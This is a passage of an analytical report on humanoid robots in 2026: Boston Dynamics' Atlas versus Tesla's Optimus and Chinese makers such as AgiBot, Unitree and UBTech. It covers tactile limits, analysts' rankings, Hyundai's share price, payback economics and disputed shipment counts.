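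More recordings would not solve this problem if they all lacked the same information. In Atlas's training system in August 2025, for example, operators received some touch signals through their equipment, but the network received only images, joint positions and the instruction. An operator might therefore loosen a grip in response to a touch signal, and the training data would show the movement but not the reason for it.

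A robot without touch sensors can still get some information about contact from its joint positions. If a part slips out of its hand, for example, the fingers close too far. Cameras can also reveal a slip if the hand isn't blocking the view. Engineers can also add touch readings as another input and keep the rest of the method, and Boston Dynamics has listed touch-based grip control as a future project. But existing recordings without those readings would then be less useful, so companies would have to collect many demonstrations again. The sensors would also have to survive factory work, and wear has already been a problem for the hands of Tesla's Optimus.

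The later results fit a narrower version of Brooks's argument. A robot can usually pick up rigid brackets by sight, and the 96% success rate suggests that a good deal of factory work may not need much touch. The light bulb results are better evidence for Brooks, because the same robot and hand succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing bulbs but only 36% at screwing them in. Unscrewing tolerates small errors, while screwing a bulb in requires the hand to keep it straight as the thread catches, which people do largely by feel.

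Lack of touch may not be the only reason for that drop, since screwing in a bulb also requires more precise movement. To isolate the effect of touch, researchers could train the same hand on the same demonstrations with and without touch signals. For now, Brooks's objection seems weak for parts sequencing and much stronger for later jobs such as plugging in cables or fitting rubber seals.

### Why doesn't a backflip lead to skilled hands?

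Robots usually learn acrobatics by reinforcement learning in a simulator, as Unitree's boxing robots did. This works well for a backflip because the engineers know the robot's body, and the software can compare attempts using a simple score based on height, angle and landing.

When a robot handles objects, its software has much less to rely on. The robot may not know how heavy or slippery a part is until it has picked it up. Its fingers touch the part in several places at once, and a slight change in friction can make the part turn in the hand. Simulators calculate such contacts poorly. Success is also harder to score, since a program can easily check that a robot is standing but not that a cable is properly seated behind a panel.

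Inserting a pin also requires more accuracy than walking. A robot can land a foot two centimeters from its target and shift its weight to compensate, but a pin that is two millimeters off may not go into its hole, and pushing harder can damage the part.

Little of Atlas's skill at balancing carries over to handling parts. The controller that keeps it balanced while it sorts parts is built on the system Boston Dynamics used for parkour and dancing. It lets Atlas crouch beside a bin without falling, but people still had to demonstrate how to get the parts out.

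## How did observers rank Atlas, Optimus and the Chinese robots?

By February 2026 the public had seen Atlas walk, sort roof moldings and turn a cartwheel, but nobody had published a record of it working a full shift. Observers still ranked it against its rivals, and they disagreed largely because they were measuring different things. Bloomberg gathered many of the Korean brokers' views in a late February story, which The Star ran as *Rise of the robots pits Hyundai's Atlas against Musk's Optimus*. Constellation Research's *At CES 2026, humanoid robots are everywhere* (2026) rejected the idea of a contest while the show was still open.

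| Observer | Verdict | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|
| CNET Group's journalists | Atlas was the best robot at CES | Walk, design and expected factory use |
| Yoo Jiwoong, Daol Investment & Securities | Atlas stands out from all its rivals | Payload |
| James Hong, Macquarie Securities Korea | Hyundai is ahead of most carmakers | Timetable, factories and management |
| Kang Seongjin, KB Securities | Hyundai leads Tesla | Hardware, simulation and production plans |
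| Esther Yim, Samsung Securities | Atlas is level with Optimus, thanks to partners | Range of technology |
| TaeYong Choi, DS Investment & Securities | Tesla has the cost advantage; Hyundai is a strong second | Dependence on suppliers |
| BGR | China is ahead | Number of robots and price |
| Esteban Kolsky, Constellation Research | Humanoids are a mistake | Efficiency of the human form |
| Alex Panas, McKinsey | It depends on the job | Usefulness |

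### What did the CNET award recognize?

CNET Group, which includes CNET, PCMag, Mashable, ZDNET and Lifehacker, named Atlas the best robot of the show on January 8. The panel of more than 40 people that chose it was impressed by the prototype's "naturalistic walking gait" and said the "sleek" product version was ready to go into Hyundai's factories that year, according to Hyundai Motor Group's *Boston Dynamics Atlas Named 'Best Robot' in Best of CES™ 2026 Awards* (2026).

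The first reason is fair, although an engineer was steering the robot. The second was premature by about two years, because Hyundai planned to send the 2026 robots to a training center and start using Atlas in its Georgia car plant by 2028.

The award doesn't show whether Atlas is better than Optimus. Only CES exhibitors were eligible, according to ZDNET's *Best of CES 2026 awards* (2026), and Tesla apparently didn't exhibit its robot. A winner needed to meet just one of several criteria, such as introducing a compelling new concept or solving a consumer problem, so a robot could win without doing any useful work. The category wasn't limited to humanoids. *Hyundai's Atlas humanoid wins best robot award at CES 2026* (Byun, 2026) reports that Atlas beat finalists including the Solar Mars Bot from Jackery, a maker of portable power supplies.

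CNET Group is an official partner of CES and presented the prizes on the show organizer's stage, according to the Consumer Technology Association's *Best of CES 2026 by CNET Group* (2026). CNET Group and the organizer both benefit if the winners are exciting. Nothing suggests that this influenced the choice of Atlas, which most reporters at the show also admired. But there were many prizes, and AGIBOT put out a release listing those its own robots had won from other outlets that week.

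### Why did Korean brokers favor Atlas?

Securities firms published the most detailed case for Atlas. They benefit from investor excitement about Hyundai because they earn money when clients trade shares, and some could also earn fees if Boston Dynamics lists on a stock market. Some of their numbers came from Boston Dynamics itself. The Star reported that the company briefed analysts on the likely price during CES, and the claim that a robot pays for itself within two years also came from the company.

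Hong, at Macquarie, argued that Hyundai had a timetable, large factories and managers who knew how to carry out a plan, and that most carmakers lacked even these. Hong acknowledged that execution and speed were still in question. The argument is about Hyundai's chances, and it would hold even if Atlas were only an average robot.

Kang, at KB Securities, went much further, according to Financial News' *Hyundai Motor's robotics technology is ahead of Tesla* (2026). Kang put Hyundai ahead of Tesla on hardware quality, simulation and training, commercial strategy, and its plan for mass production. The last two are plans, and Tesla also planned a production line that could make a million robots a year.

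The analysts also disagreed about whether Atlas's partners were a strength. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can Hyundai zoom past Toyota in market cap?* (2026), Yim said Boston Dynamics alone could not match Tesla or the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, which develop their own AI models, chips and robots. Yim thought Atlas could be considered on par with Optimus once Google's models, Nvidia's chips and Hyundai's factories were included. In the same article, Koh Tae-bong of iM Securities said Optimus effectively dominated the market. Koh argued that Hyundai had been unable to match Tesla's real-world data but that DeepMind could help it catch up.

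That is a reasonable hope, but DeepMind also works with Apptronik, and its agreement with Boston Dynamics had no public deadline. Giving Atlas full credit for the partnership in February made it look stronger than its work with Google's models had so far justified.

Choi and colleagues at DS Investment saw the same partners as a cost. They argued that Tesla's system needs no outside help, while Hyundai has to pay an "Nvidia tax" and other suppliers out of its margin. The tax on chips looks small for now, since the $1,999 Nvidia module announced at CES would be about 1.5% of the price of a $135,000 robot, although Atlas may need a more expensive one. The same module would be 10% of the price of a $20,000 robot, so the argument gets stronger as robots get cheaper. Tesla also has to spend money developing its own chips, and it has to sell a great many robots to spread that expense. Google's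 charge for its models, if it makes one, could matter more than the chips, but none has been disclosed.

Choi still recommended taking Hyundai seriously, because even a million Tesla robots a year by 2030 would not satisfy demand and the market would need a big second supplier. *Tesla's Humanoid Rival Has Arrived* (Kim, 2026) reports that Kim Sung-rae of Hanwha Investment & Securities thought Boston Dynamics had an advantage in getting to mass production quickly, but valued it at $99.3 billion, against $280 billion for Tesla's humanoid business.

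Chea (2026), in the newspaper article *Optimus joins Tesla's line, but Atlas can't even cross Hyundai's plant*, ranked the companies by deployment and reached a different result. Tesla and Figure AI came out ahead because their robots had already been inside car factories, while Hyundai's Korean union was refusing to admit a single Atlas without an agreement. Hyundai intended to start in Georgia, so the refusal threatened its later expansion more than its first deployment. The headline also omits Atlas's October 2025 trial at the Georgia plant.

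### Who put China first, and who rejected the contest?

In BGR's view, China clearly led in quantity, and its makers were also moving faster toward mass production. BGR did not judge which country made the better robots, since buyers want different things. The Star also reported that Chinese companies had shipped the vast majority of the world's humanoids in 2025 and charged less for them.

BGR also cited 7,705 Chinese patent filings related to humanoids over five years, against 1,561 from the United States. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI gets physical* (2025) gave 5,590 and 1,442. The totals evidently depend on what the researchers counted, but China has about four or five times as many in both. Patents are weak evidence of how well a robot works. Sales volume is better evidence, because a maker with thousands of robots in use finds out which parts break and can order motors more cheaply. But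 a robot that dances at events doesn't teach its maker much about sorting car parts, and AgiBot intended its small X2 for the entertainment market, according to a TechCrunch comment in AgiBot's release.

Kolsky, who writes a newsletter for company boards, called humanoids "the worst possible path we can take". Kolsky argued that the human body is inefficient, that nobody starting from scratch would design it, and that humanoids, like people, adapt badly to new environments. The argument about inefficiency has some force, especially against legs on a flat factory floor, but it doesn't rebut the usual reason for the human shape, which is that the building and the tools already suit it. Atlas also departs from the human body wherever Boston Dynamics saw an advantage, as with joints that rotate fully. The argument about adaptability seems wrong about people, who can usually learn a new workstation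 in a few days, and humanoid makers are trying to copy that ability.

Panas, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey who helped lead a robotics panel at CES, took a milder view. Panas said the robots' form would depend on their use, and might be humanoid in some cases and not in others, WBUR reported. McKinsey advises companies on many kinds of technology, so it has little stake in humanoids winning. On this view, Atlas's main competitor for a job might be a cheap arm on wheels, which none of the brokers' comparisons with Tesla considered.

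### What did Hyundai's share price show?

Hyundai Motor's shares rose about 80% in the two weeks after Atlas appeared, according to The Star. Other reports give figures from 65% to 85%, mainly because they use different dates. The shares were at about 296,500 won at the end of 2025, according to Financial News (2026), and 308,500 won on January 6, according to Chea. They closed at 549,000 won on January 21, Transport Topics' *Hyundai's Value Leaps Past GM's on Robotics* reported. That was 85% above the year-end price and 78% above the January 6 price. Two days later they had fallen to 510,000 won, which was 65% above the January 6 price and is the gain Chea reported.

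At the January 21 price, Hyundai Motor was worth about $76.4 billion, more than General Motors. It had gained roughly $35 billion in three weeks. The price in SoftBank's old contract implied a value of about $3.4 billion for all of Boston Dynamics, and Hyundai Motor owns only part of that company. The comparison is rough, but a gain about ten times Boston Dynamics' implied value is hard to explain by the contract alone.

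Investors had other reasons to buy Hyundai's shares, which had been cheap compared with its profits. The company was working with Nvidia on self-driving cars, a field where it had struggled for years. Koh described the rally as a change in perception, because seeing Atlas had convinced the market that Hyundai "might actually be able to pull it off".

The brokers' rankings and the rally do not independently confirm each other. The highest analyst target in December was 470,000 won. After the shares passed it, the firms raised their targets. Samsung Securities went to 850,000 won, and Kang more than doubled KB's target to 800,000 won. The higher targets may have encouraged more buying.

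By the end of February, Hyundai's shares had reached 674,000 won, but Jason Lui's team at BNP Paribas had downgraded them to neutral. The team considered the car business fairly valued after subtracting Boston Dynamics and Hyundai's other stakes. It also cut its forecast of Hyundai's 2026 earnings by 22%, mostly because of US tariffs. Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor's New Business Value Reassessed... Target Price Raised to 770,000 Won* attributed later falls in the share price to the conflict in Iran in March and rising US bond yields in May.

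The January rise in Hyundai's share price shows that investors came to expect much more from the company. It isn't evidence that Atlas was better than Optimus, because Atlas could do the same things on January 21 as on January 5.

### How do the robots compare?

The table shows the situation in early 2026. Figures marked "published" come from the maker or a seller, and those marked "estimate" come from an analyst.

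| Robot | Payload | Height and weight | Price | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Published: 50 kg briefly, 30 kg sustained | 1.9 m, 90 kg | Estimate: $130,000–$140,000 | Fully booked for 2026; more customers from early 2027 |
| Optimus | Estimate: 20 kg | New version not yet public | Musk's target: $20,000–$30,000 | Not on sale |
| Unitree G1 | Estimate: under 20 kg | Just over 1.2 m, 36 kg | Published: $13,500 | On sale, including online |
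| AgiBot X2 | Estimate: under 20 kg | About the same as the G1 | Reported: about $14,000 | Shipping |
| AgiBot G2 | Estimate: under 20 kg | Nearly 1.8 m, more than 180 kg | Unknown | Shipping |

All the payload estimates come from Yoo, who gave 20 kg for Optimus and "even less" for Chinese robots in general. One estimate can hardly apply to both the G1 and the G2, which weighs five times as much. The $14,000 price is for a "scaled-down" AgiBot robot that The Star doesn't name, probably the X2. Unitree's newest model costs $4,900.

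Unitree already had a price advantage over Atlas, since anyone could buy a G1 for about the listed amount. Tesla's advantage was still a forecast, because Musk's figure for Optimus depended on making perhaps tens of millions of the robots, according to Notebookcheck's *Replacing workers with Atlas humanoid robots may not be feasible*.

Analysts disagreed widely about Atlas:

- Yim expected a price of $130,000 to $140,000, falling by up to half once production passes 10,000 robots. Koh put it at around $150,000.
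- Notebookcheck reported in January that each robot cost $300,000 to make, and that Hyundai hoped to get this down to $130,000 by 2030.
- KB assumed a selling price of about $324,000 in 2030, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Mobis Expected to See Sharp Increase in Atlas-Related Operating Profit*.
- Goldman Sachs estimated in June that the parts cost $74,850 and that the price would start at about $120,000 and could fall to $70,000, as Shin (2026), in *'100 Million' Possible Once Atlas Mass Production Begins in Earnest*, reported.

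In May, Hyundai told investors that each Atlas would cost $140,000 to make at first and $30,000 once production passed 50,000, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants*. If so, Boston Dynamics would at first make no profit on a robot sold at Yim's price, which is common with new products and easier to accept when the buyer is a sister company. The $30,000 figure is much harder to judge because the 50,000 could be either a cumulative total or an annual rate. Hyundai's planned factory could build 50,000 robots in under two years at full output, but it is too small to build that many each year.

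### Does a 50 kg payload make Atlas fit for every plant?

Yoo concluded from the payloads that Atlas was the only humanoid suitable for all manufacturing sites, including heavy car factories. But Atlas can sustain only 30 kg, and it is unclear whether the 20 kg for Optimus is a momentary or a sustained limit, so the difference in sustained payload could be as small as 10 kg.

Lifting capacity still matters for some jobs. A robot that can lift only 20 kg can't move a 25 kg battery module, however skilled its hands are. In May, Boston Dynamics released a video of Atlas putting a 23 kg refrigerator on a table. By Yoo's figures, that would be slightly too heavy for Optimus.

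But many car parts weigh far less than that, and lighter robots have already handled them in a plant. Figure AI's robot, for which Yoo also listed a 20 kg payload, worked at BMW's factory in South Carolina for 11 months. It reportedly ran for 1,250 hours and handled 90,000 parts for 30,000 cars, or 72 parts an hour. At the reported ten hours a day, it worked about 125 days, roughly half the weekdays in that period. So 20 kg was enough for at least one job in a car factory, and if the robot had trouble working the other days, lack of strength probably had little to do with it.

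A high payload also doesn't make a robot suitable for every job in a plant. Connecting a cable takes almost no strength but is among the hardest tasks for a robot hand. Atlas would pause in a job where people pass within two meters, whatever it was carrying. Where parts are very heavy, factories usually have a hoist already, so the robot must be better than the hoist as well as Optimus. Payload increases the number of jobs Atlas might do, but which of them it can do depends on its hands, its software and the layout of the workplace.

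### Does a cartwheel show that a robot is ready for work?

On February 7, Boston Dynamics released *Atlas Airborne*, a 97-second video in which Atlas does a cartwheel and goes straight into a backflip. It had done both before, but never in one sequence. Atlas also walks across ice, slipping without falling. In the caption, the company describes this as a last run for the research version, made with help from the RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory. The robot was therefore the prototype rather than the product version.

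KB's Kang said the footage tested whether Atlas could use what it had learned in simulation in the real world without further adjustment. From its success, Kang drew the broader conclusion that Atlas could go to industrial sites without separate training and deal with unexpected situations by itself, such as a bad landing after a jump.

The first step is sound. Moving a skill from a simulator to a real robot is difficult because the simulated motors and floor never quite match the real ones, and Atlas clearly did it. Recovering from a slip is also useful, since factory floors can be oily and a 90 kg robot that falls could hurt someone. A hard landing puts large forces through the legs, so surviving one suggests that the actuators are sturdy.

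The second step doesn't follow, because skill at acrobatics carries over poorly to handling parts. After a bad landing, the robot only needs to stay upright, and its joint sensors immediately detect if it is failing. When a supplier delivers the wrong part, Atlas has to recognize the mistake and decide what to do, and acrobatics doesn't train it to do either. Even the sequencing demonstration at CES took several days to prepare.

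Stuff's *Boston Dynamics Altas appears to be training to enter the Olympics* (2026) pointed out that the video also included what went wrong before the successful take. This was unusually open of Boston Dynamics and makes the result more believable, but it also confirms that viewers were watching the best of several attempts. A factory robot has to get nearly every part right, and one good backflip doesn't show that it can.

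Boston Dynamics didn't make KB's claim itself. Robert Playter told CBS's *60 Minutes* that people would stop worrying about rogue robots "if you saw how hard we have to work" to get them to do straightforward tasks, according to eWeek's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Humanoid Robot Enters the Factory Floor*. Hyundai said it would be "years" before a single Atlas was ready to work full-time on the assembly line, The Drive's *Your Next Hyundai May Be Built by a Humanoid Robot in Georgia* reported. Six months after the cartwheel, Hyundai was still testing how much work Atlas could do and how well, according to Kim (2026), in *Atlas Launches 'Two-Shift System'… To Be Deployed on Site Within Two Years*. KB still kept its view, and Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Expected to Capture 60% of the Industrial Humanoid Market*, reported in June that the firm was citing newer videos and had a target of 1.2 million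 won for Hyundai's shares.

### Would Atlas pay for itself in two years?

An Atlas priced at $135,000, the middle of Yim's range, would have to save its owner $67,500 a year to meet the two-year payback target that The Decoder attributed to Boston Dynamics.

The Star puts wages in car plants at $20 to $38 an hour. Over a full-time year of 2,080 hours, a worker at the top of that range earns about $79,000, and Atlas would have to do 85% of that person's work to break even. A worker at the bottom earns $41,600, and Atlas would have to replace 1.6 of them. AI CERTs, a less reliable source, says Samsung's comparison used a single shift and an annual cost of $80,000, close to the top wage. But employers also pay for benefits. Live in the Future, a blog, cites US government figures that put total pay and benefits in goods-producing industries at $48.97 an hour. At that rate, Atlas would need to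 do only two-thirds of one person's work.

The promise is therefore plausible for one well-paid shift, provided that Atlas works at nearly human speed and costs little to maintain.

The hourly figures look far more attractive, but they assume much longer working hours. Hong put the cost of a $100,000 Atlas at about $5.10 an hour, less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. If the price is the only expense, the robot would have to work about 19,600 hours to reach that figure, which is 2.2 years nonstop or 9.4 years of single shifts. Hong's assumptions are unpublished, so it is unclear which schedule is closer to Macquarie's, or whether the figure includes repairs.

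Samsung Securities did explain an earlier estimate, from October 2025, which assumed a $100,000 robot working 22 hours a day for five years and came to $3.40 an hour. The purchase price accounts for $2.49 of that, leaving 91 cents an hour, or about $7,300 a year, for everything else. In March 2026, Yim gave $9.40 an hour for a $135,000 robot and $1.30 for a $30,000 one. The more expensive robot costs 4.5 times as much to buy but 7.2 times as much per hour, so Yim must have assumed it would also wear out sooner, work fewer hours or need more upkeep.

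The next table keeps the price fixed to make the effect of these assumptions easier to see. It uses a $135,000 robot that lasts five years and costs $10,000 a year to maintain, roughly in line with Samsung's allowance. Half speed means the robot takes two hours to do what a person does in one.

| How Atlas works | Cost of an hour's human work | Payback against $20 an hour | Payback against $38 an hour |
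|---|---|---|---|
| 22 hours a day, human speed | $4.61 | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| 22 hours a day, half speed | $9.22 | 1.9 years | 0.9 years |
| One shift, human speed | $17.79 | 4.3 years | 2.0 years |
| One shift, half speed | $35.58 | 12.5 years | 4.6 years |

In this comparison, whether a robot is worth buying depends more on how many hours it works than on the price differences analysts argued about. On one shift at half speed, it would wear out long before it paid for itself against a worker paid $20 an hour. Working around the clock, it could be slow and still pay for itself within the two-year target at either wage.

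Robots can make up for low speed by working long hours. Welding robots at HD Hyundai Samho's shipyard in South Korea work more slowly than people but run for an average of 16 hours a day, and Korea JoongAng Daily reported that they more than double daily output. They presumably also spend more of each hour welding than a person does.

But the hours a robot can usefully work also depend on the plant's schedule. If the assembly line runs for ten hours a day, a robot sorting parts for it can fill some racks in advance, but it will soon run out of space. To keep Atlas working longer, Hyundai would have to keep the whole plant running, either by automating most of the other jobs or by paying people to work at night. The 22-hour figures therefore apply much better to a plant that already runs two or three shifts.

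Atlas's speed is just as uncertain. Kang assumed that the robot could work faster than people and effectively all day, according to Financial News (2026), but no published test from early 2026 supports the assumption about speed. KB's other assumptions were less generous, with a price of $324,000 and a life of only three years. That comes to $108,000 a year, or about the wages of two workers at the $52,000 KB assumed. A robot running around the clock covers the hours of more than four full-time jobs, so it would still pay for itself at a little over half human speed. On a single shift, it would have to work more than twice as fast as a person.

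None of these calculations include the cost of the people who look after the robots. Playter told *60 Minutes* that robots have to be managed, trained and serviced. One technician earning $38 an hour and watching ten robots would add $3.80 to the cost of every robot-hour, three-quarters of Macquarie's figure. Goldman Sachs also counted maintenance and collecting training data among the costs that have to fall before humanoids can spread. *Hyundai's Robot Bet Raises A Big Question* (George, 2026) reports that Playter wants to offer Atlas by subscription. Depending on the terms, Boston Dynamics could have to pay if a robot breaks early, which would make the two-year promise more convincing.

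Humanoids already working in factories cost far more than the forecast $5.10 an hour. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, which describes Agility Robotics' machines at a Schaeffler parts plant, puts their cost at roughly that of human labor. Those robots are not Atlas, though, and prices should fall.

Even cheap robots would cut the cost of a car by less than some forecasts imply. Samsung Securities suggested in 2025 that robots could cut manufacturing costs from about 80% of a car's price to as little as 44%. Juncheul Jung, Hyundai's head of manufacturing, told reporters at CES that labor makes up about 5% to 10% of the cost of making a vehicle. Replacing every worker with a free robot would therefore lower manufacturing costs from 80% of the price to 72% at best. The rest of Samsung's saving would have to come from running the plant for longer and spreading its fixed costs over more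 cars, which Hyundai would then have to sell.

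## Who has shipped the most humanoid robots?

AgiBot shipped the most humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and Unitree the second most, according to all three research firms that counted both companies. No American or South Korean maker ranked near the top. The brokers who favored Atlas in February were judging its payload and Hyundai's plans rather than shipments.

Shipments are better evidence of demand than production targets, since a customer usually has to order a robot before it ships. But they don't show how the robots are used, which may be for sorting parts, dancing at a shopping center or nothing at all in a laboratory.

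### Did AgiBot or Unitree lead in 2025?

Omdia, a London research firm, estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. It credited AgiBot with 5,168, Unitree with 4,200 and UBTech with 1,000, according to TechNode (2026). Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* reported that Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500.

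Omdia published those estimates in early January, and Unitree's own figures turned out to be much higher. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites them from the prospectus for Unitree's stock market listing. The company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025 and shipped 5,511, but recorded only 5,215 as sold because some customers had not formally accepted their robots by the end of the year. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) accordingly ranked Unitree first in the world.

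Unitree and AgiBot were close to a tie. Unitree's sales figure is only 47 robots above Omdia's estimate for AgiBot, and IDC, another research firm, put AgiBot at about 5,200, according to CGTN (2026). By June, Fortune (2026) was citing Omdia figures of more than 5,000 robots for each company, so Omdia had apparently raised its estimate for Unitree.

Tesla's position also depends on which count is used. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* attributed nearly 5% of that year's 16,000 humanoid "installations" to Tesla, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). That is almost 800 robots, compared with Omdia's maximum of 500. Tesla was not selling Optimus, so Counterpoint may have included robots that Tesla installed in its own buildings. Even by the higher figure, AgiBot shipped more than six times as many robots as Tesla.

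### Why do the totals for 2026 disagree?

Five organizations published totals for the first half of 2026, and the largest is more than twice the smallest. The figures come from TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026), Counterpoint Research (2026), Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026), ChinaTechNews (2026), and Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). The column for other makers is the total minus AgiBot's and Unitree's shipments.

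| Who counted | Total | AgiBot | Unitree | Other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global, a California research firm | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 | 9,700 | More than 7,000 | About 5,500 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | More than 8,600 | About 5,000 | About 11,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | More than 30,000, Chinese makers only | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
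| Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 (China) | More than 40,000, China only | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The research firms differ most on the smaller makers. IDC counted about twice as many robots from them as the other two firms did, but fewer from Unitree.

**Small robots** probably explain part of that gap. Yicai's *机构称中国机器人全球出货量占比超七成，上半年智元出货量超宇树* (2026) lists Booster, which sells child-sized humanoids, first among the other leading makers in IDC's report. Neither Counterpoint nor Smart Analytics Global included Booster in its top five. Small models make up much of the industry's volume. For example, only 1,300 of the 5,200 robots that IDC attributed to AgiBot in 2025 were full-size.

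**Wheeled robots** explain less of the difference between the counts than one might expect. All three research firms list Galbot, whose robots roll on wheels, among the leading makers, so none of them requires a humanoid to have two legs. The two Chinese industry bodies may also have counted simpler machines, such as a pair of arms on a mobile base, but neither published a definition that would settle this.

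**The stage of delivery** at which robots are counted makes a modest difference. Unitree built about 10% more robots in 2025 than it booked as sold, so counting production instead of sales would raise its total but come nowhere near doubling it. AgiBot said it had built a cumulative 20,000 robots by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), but that figure counts production, not sales, and goes back to its earliest models.

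AgiBot has quoted two totals for its first half. In September it gave Yicai a figure of more than 8,600 robots, matching IDC's, and a month later it cited Counterpoint's 9,700. The research firms rely partly on estimates and on what makers tell them, so a difference of 1,000 robots is not surprising.

The 40,000 figure is much harder to believe. If AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about 17,000, the rest of China must have shipped at least 23,000, four times as many as Counterpoint found for all other makers worldwide. Counterpoint's worldwide total reached only about 38,000 after nine months, according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). The committee exists to promote the industry and used the number as evidence that robots had moved into routine use. 廖 also pointed out that the committee's report did not disclose how it counted.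 The three research firms' range of 19,000 to 25,000 is a better guide.

### Do Chinese makers have 78% of the market or 97%?

IDC's report puts China's share of first-half shipments at 77.9%, while Smart Analytics Global puts Chinese makers' share at more than 97%. Yicai's headline presents IDC's figure as the share of shipped robots that were Chinese, which would mean foreign companies shipped more than 5,000.

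The 77.9% is the share of robots bought by Chinese customers. Yicai describes it as the Chinese market's share, and Koetsier reports IDC's finding that Chinese makers shipped 95% of the robots while Chinese customers bought about 78%. Smart Analytics Global also separates makers from buyers, and puts Chinese customers' share at more than 85%. The firms therefore nearly agree on Chinese makers' share.

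Subtracting one share from the other gives a rough estimate of exports. By IDC's figures, about 17% of the world's humanoids, or some 4,200, were Chinese robots sold abroad in six months, assuming Chinese customers bought very few foreign ones. By Smart Analytics Global's figures, the number was closer to 2,300.

Makers outside China, including Tesla, Figure, Agility, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics, together shipped at most 5% of IDC's total, or about 1,250 robots. By Smart Analytics Global's figures, they shipped fewer than 600. These counts may leave out robots that companies keep for their own factories, so they could be too low for Tesla and Hyundai.

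### What changed in the third quarter?

Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids from July to September, by Counterpoint's count. That is nearly three-quarters of the first-half total in half the time. Multiplying Counterpoint's total by each maker's share gives these approximate numbers:

| Maker | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 9,700 (43%) | 4,600 (28.8%) |
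| Unitree | 7,000 (31%) | 4,200 (26.1%) |
| UBTech | 1,000 (4.4%) | 3,200 (19.8%) |
| Booster | Not in the top five | 850 (5.3%) |
| Galbot | 1,100 (5%) | 800 (5%) |
| Leju | 650 (2.9%) | Not in the top five |

AgiBot still led, but it shipped slightly fewer robots than its quarterly average for the first half, and its lead over Unitree shrank to about 400. Over the nine months, AgiBot shipped about 14,300 and Unitree about 11,200.

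UBTech's deliveries grew the most, with about three times as many robots delivered in one quarter as in the previous two combined. The company is best known for factory humanoids, but INFOX.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) attributed its growth to a new series of lifelike robots that deal with visitors. Shops, theme parks and public places were the main source of growth for the whole market that quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

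### What do customers use the robots for?

Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026 gives the best answer. The robot counts are its shares multiplied by its total of about 22,000.

| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research, education and data collection | More than 60% | 13,500 |
| Service and guiding visitors | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
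| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

About 2,900 humanoids therefore went to manufacturers in six months, or 4,000 including warehouses. That is far more than any American company has placed in factories, but it is an upper limit on the number doing useful work, because manufacturers also buy robots to test. Ethan Qi, a deputy director at Counterpoint, said in December that industrial and warehouse use was still mostly pilot projects, INFOX.ru reported. He expects it to expand more noticeably in the first half of 2027.

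Some of the demand for humanoids comes from data collection centers set up by Chinese local governments, where people teleoperate the robots to record training data. Some English reports call them "government data centers", which wrongly suggests buildings full of computers. The centers may help make later humanoids useful, but their purchases aren't evidence that humanoids are useful now. IDC groups the centers with research, education and performances, and their combined share of shipments fell from 83.8% in 2025 to 69% in the first half of 2026.

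Entertainment is also paid work for humanoid robots, though it differs greatly from factory work. Companies in China often rent AgiBot's small X2 for events. More than 300 AgiBot robots have been performing and giving educational tours at a Chimelong theme park in southern China since September 24, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). AgiBot also supplied 100 robots as shopping guides to ASDA stores, where the X2 works more than ten hours a day. Mistakes matter less in a shop than on an assembly line, so it makes sense that these jobs came first.

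Smart Analytics Global put "industrial and commercial" uses at more than 70% of first-half shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier, while Counterpoint's shares for manufacturing, warehousing and service add up to only 37%. Most of the difference probably comes from the term "commercial", which can cover almost any robot that a business pays for, including one rented out to dance. The 70% figure is therefore not the share of robots in factories.

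### Which Chinese humanoids work in factories?

**UBTech** has the longest record of selling to factories. According to 廖, it reported selling 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, which brought in about 820 million yuan including related services. That comes to roughly $110,000 a robot, not far below the price analysts expect for Atlas, so the Chinese lead doesn't consist only of cheap, small robots. Teams of UBTech's Walker S robots have carried, sorted, assembled and inspected parts, but on trial production lines. By the end of 2025, the company could build more than 6,000 robots a year.

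UBTech's management has raised its 2026 target for the Walker S from 2,000–3,000 units to 5,000. The company delivered only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half. By the end of the third quarter the total was over 4,000, but if the new visitor-facing robots account for much of that, the Walker S is still far short of its target.

**AgiBot** has put its G2 to work at a Nanchang factory owned by Longcheer Technology, an electronics manufacturer. Gasgoo reported that the G2 covers the whole inspection line for mass-produced tablets. It checks each tablet's sound and multimedia functions, tests for unwanted radio signals, and works at the factory's normal pace. This is probably the strongest Chinese evidence, because a robot that fell behind would hold up a line making real products. The tablets are rigid, like the objects in the tasks that went well at CES. AgiBot has also placed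 groups of G2s with Joyson Electronics, which makes car parts.

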